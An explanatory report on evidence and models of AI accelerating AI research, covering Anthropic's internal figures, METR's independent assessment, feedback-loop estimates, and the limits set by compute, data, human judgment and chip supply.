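The most detailed company account is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

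Anthropic also estimates the share of its research and development that AI carries out with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The estimate is based on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

OpenAI and Google describe their use of AI in more general terms. According to Chan and colleagues' sources, OpenAI says that agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models, and Google says that AI plays some part in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation. It would be more useful to know how much inference compute each company uses for its own research, since that determines the size of its AI workforce. Cunningham and colleagues looked for public data on this and found none.

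Code output is an imperfect measure of progress, because AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing, and people ask agents for programs they would never have written themselves. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But the company would hardly have assigned someone to that job for four years, so the fixes did not save it four years of research. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

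### Tests against expert researchers

AI is furthest ahead of people where someone else has set the goal and a computer can score the result. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

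In another experiment, Claude agents designed their own research on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Their score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

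Anthropic has also tested models' judgement on real research sessions. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, decided whether the researcher's step or the tested model's was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons in November 2025 and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, a difference of about 17 cases. The test includes only decisions that turned out badly for the researchers, so a score above 50% does not mean that a model has better judgement than they do. The improvement between models is more informative.

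A person selected the problem in all these tests, so none measured whether a model can decide which problems are worth a company's time, the skill Radford's example illustrated. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed. But models still fail at some narrower tasks. For example, GPT-6 could not solve some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days.

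### Productivity trials and surveys

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on tasks randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. They took about 20% longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial is now mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's, but the developers' mistake about their own speed is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

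METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, but by February 2026 it no longer trusted the results. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most reluctant to give it up, so the trial was likely to underestimate the speed-up. Cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 also changed who signed up. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

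Surveys, by contrast, probably overstate how much AI speeds up research. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which the company considers somewhat too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises the company for not explaining what the question was or how long people spent answering it. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) says that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speed-up of about twelve times.

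### From more code to more research

The amount of code can still provide an estimate of productivity that does not depend on anyone's impressions. Thomas Kwa of METR worked out what the eightfold increase would imply if AI helped with nothing but coding. In the simplest version of the model in Kwa (2026), a researcher's output rises by

*U* = *M*^*b*

where *M* is the increase in code and *b* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If *b* is one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8 times as much research.

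For an eightfold increase in code, the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for less of the other work, such as thinking and planning experiments. If code is a poor substitute for that work, researchers will spend less of their time on coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding more than twenty times as productive. This frees a great deal of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time on coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The two effects nearly cancel when the increase, *M*, is close to *e*², or 7.4.

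They no longer cancel when the increase is much larger. The table applies Kwa's formulas to the eightfold increase and to a hypothetical fiftyfold one. As before, σ measures how easily one kind of work substitutes for another.

| Ease of substitution (σ) | Research output with 8 times the code | Research output with 50 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 times | 3.7 times |
| 1 | 2.83 times | 7.1 times |
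| 2 | 2.91 times | 13.5 times |

Code output will therefore become a much poorer guide to productivity if it keeps growing. The low estimate in the last column would also require AI to make coding about 670 times as fast per hour, and an increase that large would probably include a lot of code of little use.

Even the eightfold figure needs to be reduced, because developers seem to write more code for the same task when they use AI. In METR's 2025 trial they wrote roughly 1.8 times as much, though the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing 8 by 1.8 leaves a 4.4-fold increase. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's model gives a research speed-up of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's central estimate of the speed-up from coding agents alone is about 2.5 times, but some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions.

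Faster researchers do not speed up AI development by the same factor, because they still have to wait for experiments. Kwa uses a rule from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which

speed of research and development = (speed of researchers)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast would make development about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the speed of development would require researchers to work 3.5 times as fast. This explains how Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace, even though its staff reported much larger gains in their own work.

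### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence is how fast the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an investigation that ran from 12 August to 29 October and was staffed by the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and it also saw results for unreleased models. It took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

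METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The score grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate also depends on how METR does the analysis, and the confidence interval does not cover that uncertainty. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make part of the 1.9 measurement error. Another possible explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading. Overall, METR judges that the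 pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

Including unreleased models noticeably raises the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares the 1.9 with an earlier estimate of about 1.7, made before the data included the newest internal models. With public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the trend around it had not changed. An outsider who sees only released models may therefore notice an acceleration months late.

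METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, but considers that figure very uncertain and thinks other factors contributed in late 2025. If 80% is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, rather than 1.9.

Outsiders can assess the AECI calculation to some extent, but they have to take METR's word for most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI with the acceleration. Anthropic said its aim was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to say that material had been redacted and to publish its main conclusions. Even within METR,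 some staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence.

Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In the risk report it published in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models as of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

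The assessment covers what METR calls well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Progress on vaguer work may have been slower. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

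### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so its growth rate is roughly the sum of theirs. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year, for a total of two. If compute keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency must contribute three units to double the total to four, so it has to grow three times as fast as before. If compute used to contribute only half as much as efficiency, efficiency would have to grow 2.5 times as fast.

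Discovering those improvements takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, and the supply of chips for experiments grows no faster than before, the speed-up of researchers has to be the square of the speed-up in efficiency growth. Cotra allows for some of the acceleration to have other causes and estimates that efficiency would have to grow two to three times as fast as before, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up ideas sooner, so researchers would have to keep getting faster to maintain the pace. Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up needed at the end of 2026 is tenfold.

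This is close to the twelvefold speed-up that staff report, but the agreement is weak support because the staff reports are informal and probably too high. Kwa's estimate of about 2.5 is well below the range of four to nine, although it rests on code from the second quarter and leaves out AI's help with other work. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 1.9, the required speed-up is much smaller. If compute and efficiency contribute equally, efficiency would have to grow 1.8 times as fast, and researchers would have to be about 3.2 times as fast, before allowing for ideas running out.

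### Whether the loop sustains itself

Whether the acceleration will continue without more people or chips depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research effort, and how much further capability the added effort produces. A doubled pace does not by itself show that it will continue. Cunningham and colleagues estimate both effects, measuring capability in ECI points.

They begin with the return from research effort to capability. In their calibration, raising the logarithm of research effort by 1, or multiplying the effort by about 2.7, eventually supports a gain of about 6.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points have to raise research effort by at least as much again. Each point must therefore contribute at least

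1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15

or about 15% more research effort.

The observed figure comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity. If productivity rose fourfold while the models gained 16 ECI points after the launch of coding agents, each point contributed on average

ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09

or about 9%. Multiplying the unrounded figure by 6.5 gives a loop strength of 0.56, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

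A loop of this strength can still speed up progress a great deal. Each gain in efficiency leads to a second gain 56% as large, which leads to a third 56% as large as the second, and so on. Together they add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times the original gain. If staff and chips keep growing at steady rates, efficiency would eventually grow about 2.3 times as fast as it would without feedback. A loop well below the threshold might therefore produce METR's doubled pace, but progress would settle at the new rate instead of continuing to accelerate, provided the strength of the loop stayed the same.

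The strength of the loop is probably changing, however. The 9% is an average over the whole period since coding agents appeared, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return has risen recently. For the return to average 15% over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise about twelvefold. Anthropic staff were informally reporting a speed-up of that size by November 2026, but the models had also improved by then, so the gain would be spread over more than 16 points and the average would be below 15%.

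Two other corrections would lower the estimate. The fourfold figure matches the median in Anthropic's March survey, which the company thinks is too high. Using Kwa's figure of 2.5 instead would reduce the contribution of each point from 9% to about 6%. The calculation also assumes that making engineers four times as productive increases all research effort fourfold, including experiments. If labour accounts for only 55% of that effort, as in Greenblatt's rule, this correction alone would reduce the contribution to about 5%. Both corrections together would lower the strength of the loop to about 0.2.

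### Estimates for a fully automated company

The historical record of AI research suggests that progress could accelerate once AI did all the research. Ho and Whitfill examined three subfields of AI and found central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that, at these values and without other bottlenecks, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

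That date depends on λ as well as *r*. In the first worked case of the previous section, *r* was 1.5, λ was 0.6, and reaching the tenfold pace took 4.1 years. With the same *r* and starting rate, it takes about 1.8 years if λ is 1.4, which is the average of Chan and colleagues' historical estimates and is implausibly high. The shorter timescale therefore deserves less confidence than the finding that *r* is above 1.

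The loop's current strength can be 0.56 even if *r* is above 1. Before full automation, the strength is *r* × *x*, where *x* is the percentage by which research effort rises when efficiency rises by 1%. If *r* is 1.5, a strength of 0.56 means that *x* is about 0.37. Full automation would raise *x* to about 1, because each gain in efficiency would then enlarge the whole workforce. Ho and Whitfill's figures therefore describe a fully automated company, which does not yet exist, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figure is for a company in which people still do much of the important work.

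Historical estimates of *r* are uncertain because researchers calculate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort, and they disagree on how fast efficiency has grown. Figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues show how much this disagreement affects *r*. Staff numbers at leading companies have grown by a factor of two to three a year, and the supply of chips by a factor of about 3.3. If a third of research spending goes to staff and the rest to compute, total effort has grown about threefold a year. The table shows the *r* that each estimate of efficiency growth would imply.

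| Estimated yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Part of training covered | *r* if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Main stage, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Main stage, frontier models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Main stage | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | Whole process | 1.1 |
| 10 times | Whole process | 2.1 |

The choice of efficiency estimate alone can move *r* from well below the threshold to far above it. The estimates differ partly because some cover only the main stage of training, which leaves out later improvements such as reinforcement learning. Developers have also stopped publishing how much compute they use for training, so estimates for models since 2024 are especially uncertain.

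### A simulation of the uncertainty

Tadepalli's simulation draws each uncertain quantity from a range of plausible values, and acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of the draws. For this to happen in the model, efficiency must improve fast enough to expand the AI workforce, and AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Each condition has its own return, which must be above 1.

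For the human tasks, Tadepalli combines the trend in METR's time horizon with the distribution of task lengths in AI research, assuming that the share of tasks longer than *h* hours falls as a power of *h*. If the power were one half, for example, doubling the horizon would reduce the share that only people can do by about 29%. With horizons doubling every four to seven months, the estimated return on capability is 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22).

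The return on efficiency is only 1.07, with an interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and it is the lower of the two returns in 80% of draws. This mostly explains the 49% result. If the possible values are spread evenly around 1.07 on a logarithmic scale, about 56% of them are above 1, and some of those draws fail the condition on capability.

The 49% extrapolates from past rates of progress, and the model leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training, so the figure is not a forecast that an intelligence explosion has an even chance of happening. The model also uses the time horizon to estimate which research tasks AI can take over, although METR's tests underrepresent work whose quality is hard to judge. If research contains more of that work than the tests do, the estimated return on capability is too high, and efficiency may not be the tighter limit.

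Better data could change the answer substantially. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth leads to a self-sustaining acceleration, but 85% of those in the fastest fifth do. Knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The leading companies could supply much of the missing data by publishing how much compute they used to train their models since 2024 and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems.

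## What could slow or stop the research loop

Tadepalli's simulation leaves out the compute for experiments, one of the largest items in an AI company's research budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into experiments and only 10% into the final training runs of its models. Millions of AI researchers would achieve little if they all had to wait for the same chips. A shortage of data, the length of training runs and the tasks that AI can't yet do could also hold up progress.

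### Experimental compute

How much a shortage of chips matters depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Researchers with few chips can study old results, discard ideas that will probably fail and test the rest on small models. Economists call labour and compute substitutes if this works well, and complements if every idea needs its own training run. The table uses a standard formula in which σ again measures how easily one replaces the other. It assumes that the two start out equally important and that the stock of chips never grows.

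| Ease of substitution (σ) | Output with 2 times the researchers | With 10 times | With 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (complements) | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 1 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 2 (substitutes) | 1.5 times | 4.3 times | 266 times |

In the top row, no number of researchers can more than double output.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how AI companies respond to prices. When chips become cheaper relative to salaries, a company will usually buy more chips per researcher. Chips then take up a larger share of its budget if chips and researchers are substitutes, and a smaller share if they are complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

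How far the research loop can go depends heavily on how much compute each experiment needs. Chan and colleagues read Whitfill and Wu's limited data as ruling out an explosion from software alone if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. Suppose a company's experimental compute and its largest training run both grow tenfold. It can run ten times as many experiments if small ones are still informative, but no more than before if each has to be a fixed fraction of the largest run. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's supply of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's chip supply grew at that rate and its experiments had to grow in proportion to its training runs, it would have to run 18% to 34% fewer experiments each year.

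Developers can already predict some results of large runs from very small ones, and more research might improve these predictions. But a method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and nobody has published enough data to show how often that happens. AI systems that do research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, though it didn't say how large the share had become.

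The best test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. This would be expensive, though AI agents could stand in for some of the people. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheap survey that asks managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling is too small a change to distinguish the cases, because the answers in the table for twice the researchers range only from 1.3 to 1.5, which is well within the error of a manager's guess. Asking about ten or a hundred times the researchers would distinguish them better, although managers have no experience of such an increase.

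### Gains that appear only at larger scale

Some algorithmic improvements help large models much more than small ones. The yearly efficiency gains listed earlier for small models (1.5-fold) and frontier models (2.5-fold) come from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues in 2025. The usual calculation ignores this difference and treats capability as algorithmic efficiency *A* multiplied by training compute *T*. For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative:

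capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

In the alternative model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose that *A* and *T* both start at 1, and AI researchers then improve the algorithms a hundredfold while compute stays the same. The usual formula gives a hundredfold gain in capability, but the alternative gives no gain. If the company later obtains ten times as much compute, capability rises a hundredfold in the alternative model.

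That jump would mislead anyone who estimates algorithmic progress in the usual way, as the part of the gain that extra compute doesn't explain. They would attribute a factor of ten to better algorithms even though no algorithm had improved that year. Historical estimates of *r* may contain the same error, since they come from a period when compute was growing quickly. If *r* was measured at 1.5 in those years, it could be much lower for a company with a fixed stock of chips. The 6.5 ECI points in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration could also be wrong, because they took the figure from the effect of training compute and assumed that better algorithms have the same effect.

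But developers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. A company that couldn't buy more chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that work better on the chips it had. Large gains at a fixed small scale are possible. Better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That figure measures how much faster developers can reproduce an old capability, which is easier than reaching a new one with the same compute.

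Researchers could test whether the advantage of new methods depends on compute by training models with old and new methods at several compute budgets. If the advantage shrinks steadily as the budget falls, an intelligence explosion on a fixed supply of chips is less likely than the historical record suggests.

### Data and checkable feedback

Models have learned mostly from text on the internet, and Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of such text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace. Experts can write extra examples, but they may struggle once a model is better at the work than they are.

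In mathematics and coding, developers have largely avoided this problem through reinforcement learning with automatic checks. AI research is partly suited to this method, because an agent can change a training program and see whether the resulting model learns faster. In biology, the check may be a laboratory experiment, which is slow, expensive and noisy.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI researchers could produce much of the missing data themselves. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in the main stage of training than better model designs did. Patel (2026) explains in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that the data improved mainly through filtering text and generating synthetic text, which machine-learning researchers can do without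 expertise in the subject matter. Cunningham and colleagues are less sure that these improvements can continue. They think filtering probably brings a one-time gain, while the supply of tasks for reinforcement learning may be easier to expand.

One of Patel's critics, Cindy Wu, objects that most of the work is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model can't game. Patel replies that good general measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Another is whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. These would be hard to game, but they don't cover everything a developer needs to measure. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, none of the designs was useful, which supports Wu's objection. Developers could settle part of the dispute by training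 a model only on tasks with automatic checks and then having experts judge its work in subjects without such checks.

### Tasks that still need people

Suppose a round of research takes ten days, and people spend two of them deciding what to try and what the results mean. If AI cuts the other eight days to one, the round takes three days, and the human share of the time rises from a fifth to two thirds. Even if AI did its part instantly, the round would still take two days. Amdahl's law limits the speedup from a team of agents in the same way.

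The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects that companies can hand over any task they understand well enough to specify, but that people will keep the work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. Narayanan points to software engineering, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code. These teams release software moderately faster, but it is unclear how much users have gained. Narayanan also considers the human bottleneck desirable because it gives people regular opportunities for oversight.

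*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes an experiment on this kind of judgment. Researchers gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the papers' human authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for a study, but they used feedback poorly and persisted with approaches that had clearly failed. Narayanan's research also found weaknesses in creativity and judgment, though he thinks models might overcome them soon.

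Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, considers such judgment less important in AI research than in other fields, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true while an AI company mainly wants a method that works. One example is the transformer, the design behind current language models. AI researcher Sholto Douglas believes that people could have invented it two years earlier by combining known ideas. Patient search by many agents might find more such combinations. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem without having to think of an important question, because someone had already stated the problem precisely. But a company's research agenda contains few problems like it.

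Even where agents need no help, they may soon run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and Manish Shetty formalised this in 2026 as an apple-picking model, in which agents working alone on an algorithm quickly hit diminishing returns, as pickers do after clearing the low branches. Adding more agents of the same ability then doesn't help much. Further progress depends on how much more capable the next model is and how many harder improvements remain. The programming agent that set no records in its last 23 attempts may have run out of improvements within its reach.

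Even before the easy ideas run out, adding agents also brings a less than proportional gain. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises an analysis by Ord in which a team with ten times as many agents achieves only as much as one agent with three to five times as many tokens. That corresponds to a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. This is an early estimate, based on agent teams rather than AI research as a whole. Clark thinks it is still high enough for large teams to make an intelligence explosion more likely.

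The bottleneck need not be permanent. In Davidson and colleagues' model, fast enough automation in both software and hardware could in principle cause an explosion even though some tasks lag behind. Nobody knows which tasks will lag longest. A company could learn more by giving a real training problem to agents alone, people alone and mixed teams, and recording how much progress each makes as its budget grows. If the agents' progress levels off early while the mixed teams keep improving, people are still contributing something that more agents can't replace.

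### Training runs that take months

More researchers can't make a training run finish sooner. If a company trains each new generation from scratch in three months, it completes at most four generations a year, even if AI designs each successor in an afternoon. A minimum time per generation rules out a finite-time singularity, as Ord showed.

A company can shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training run, for example with more reinforcement learning. It can also use efficiency gains to shorten the main run, but it then gives up some of the improvement in capability that those gains could have bought. If efficiency doubles, the company can train an equally capable model in half the time or a better model in the same time.

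Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far these methods can go. Developers could provide some by reporting when each gain occurs. If most of a model's improvement comes from updates between large training runs, the three months a large run takes would do little to slow progress. It would slow progress more if the gains from updates soon level off and only a new large run restores the pace.

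### Narrow gains and growth spurts

An acceleration could stay confined to AI research because the feedback loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capability, which helps to find better algorithms. Broad capability is useful in the rest of the economy. Whether it also accelerates depends on the pass-through, the percentage by which it rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%. The condition is

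strength of the narrow loop + change in the pass-through > 1

The first term, the strength of the loop, includes the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The second is the percentage change in the pass-through from algorithmic efficiency to broad capability for each 1% rise in efficiency. If the loop has a strength of 1.2, efficiency accelerates. But if the pass-through falls by 0.3% for each 1% rise in efficiency, the two terms add up to 0.9. Because this total is below 1, broad capability keeps improving, but at a declining percentage rate. The pass-through might fall because practical work needs data that better algorithms don't supply.

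Progress in the algorithms may come in spurts. In the earlier example, a training process has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one part to a tenth. Before the cut, making that part 1% more efficient would have reduced the total compute by about 0.5%. Afterwards, the part uses only about 9% of the total, so the same improvement reduces the total by only about 0.09%. Another spurt can't begin until AI can improve the other part. A spurt can also end because one component reaches its natural limit. For instance, if a program uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency, rewriting the program can at most double its speed.

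Patel accepts that current models are narrow and says that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't replace a video editor. But it is better than GPT-3 at almost everything, because improvements to learning methods tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, engineers designed the transformer for translation, and it later proved useful for images. Patel expects AI researchers to compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6 into a single year, and the result to be general. Cunningham and colleagues partly agree, since a narrow system might discover, say, an algorithm that learns from very few examples. They still consider a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term.

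An assessor can look for the difference by comparing progress on tasks that can be checked automatically with progress on work that experts have to grade. Companies could also help by reporting which parts of the training process AI has improved most. A rapid gain in one part, with the others unchanged, would suggest a spurt.

### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, makes the broadest recent argument that these limits will prevent a runaway. Naam, a technology forecaster and novelist, expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reduces the case to four points:

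- OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process.
- Each further gain in capability speeds up research by less than the one before.
- Faster progress requires exponentially more compute and money.
- The rate of AI progress has not yet accelerated.

Naam's estimate implies a loop strength between 0.1 and 0.2. He uses a model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own inputs give 0.56. That would need to rise only 1.8-fold to reach the threshold. A few assumptions could explain much of the gap, since the two corrections in the previous section lower the 0.56 to about 0.2. Naam's lower figure, a fivefold rise to the threshold, is therefore plausible for late 2026. It is harder to justify for a fully automated company, because full automation would itself strengthen the loop.

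Work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas supports the point about rising costs. According to Smith, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last, and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Under Jones's equation, however, the cost rises whenever β is positive, including when *r* is above 1 and progress accelerates.

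METR's later assessment contradicts Naam's claim that there was no acceleration. Six weeks after the essay, METR judged that Anthropic's pace had about doubled. Naam calls Anthropic's redactions to that assessment irresponsible and wants the company to release data as detailed as OpenAI's.

Naam's strongest evidence concerns how long a task AI can complete inside the companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google with time horizons derived by converting ECI scores into METR's measure. At 80% success, the derived horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gives 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate. This implies that OpenAI's estimate is about 12 minutes, while Google's works out at about 9 minutes.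 Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. These findings are a serious challenge to forecasts like the extrapolations Chan and colleagues cite, in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028.

The comparison depends heavily on fitted curves. The 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index and lies in a range where METR regarded its own measurements as unreliable. Because the estimated horizon grows exponentially with the ECI score, a small error in the fitted slope greatly changes the estimate at the top of the scale. The slow growth from June to October covers too few months and new models to establish a different long-term trend.

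Naam also responds to readers' objections that the ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible. The last could have a large effect. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With the steepness assumed earlier for METR's curve, this would make the 80% horizon about a fifth as long, but would shorten the 50% horizon by only about a third. Impossible tasks could explain part of a 33-fold gap, though they would have to be very common to explain all of it. Publishing the 50% horizons, and removing the tasks that experts also failed, would show how much of the gap is real.

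Research can also speed up even if the internal horizon is short. An engineer can save time by giving an agent 12-minute tasks, checking the results and repeating the one in five that fail. If Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, its pace could have doubled while the horizons at OpenAI and Google stayed short. Naam's data cast doubt on the next step, in which agents work on a research project for weeks without anyone checking them.

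## More chips and more money

A shortage of chips causes several of the limits on automated research. With more chips, a company could run more experiments, serve more customers and keep more AI researchers at work. It can get more computing power by using chips that already exist, designing better ones, or paying for more factories and power plants. These options differ most in how long they take.

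### From days to years

| Channel | Typical delay | What AI already contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Using chips that already exist | Days to about three months | Better scheduling and faster programs |
| Designing better chips | One to three years | Help with parts of the design |
| Building factories and power plants | Two years to a decade | Mainly the revenue that pays for them |

A company can switch its own chips from serving customers to research almost at once, or rent someone else's. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent a whole data centre, with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, from its competitor xAI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Newly delivered chips take a little longer to put to work. The cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install them in early 2025, but only weeks by the end of the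 year.

AI has produced measurable gains in this first channel. Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve, its program-editing system, recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. A faster version of one routine also cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%, though that gain could equally count as algorithmic efficiency. In chip design, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips. These gains are all small compared with what companies gain each year by buying more chips. There is little sign so far that AI helps build factories or power plants faster.

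### How fast the stock is growing, and what limits it

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and the world's stock had tripled in a year. OpenAI's stock grew about fourfold, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, mostly because it added more chips. The power capacity of its data centres rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, a factor of about 3.2, so computing capacity per gigawatt rose by a factor of only about 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, better chips account for roughly a fifth of OpenAI's fourfold increase.

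Electricity supply alone rules out many more years of growth at this rate. If OpenAI's capacity kept tripling each year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, close to the average electricity consumption of the whole United States. OpenAI already expects slower growth, with an internal forecast of a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. Reaching 12 gigawatts, for example, would mean growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

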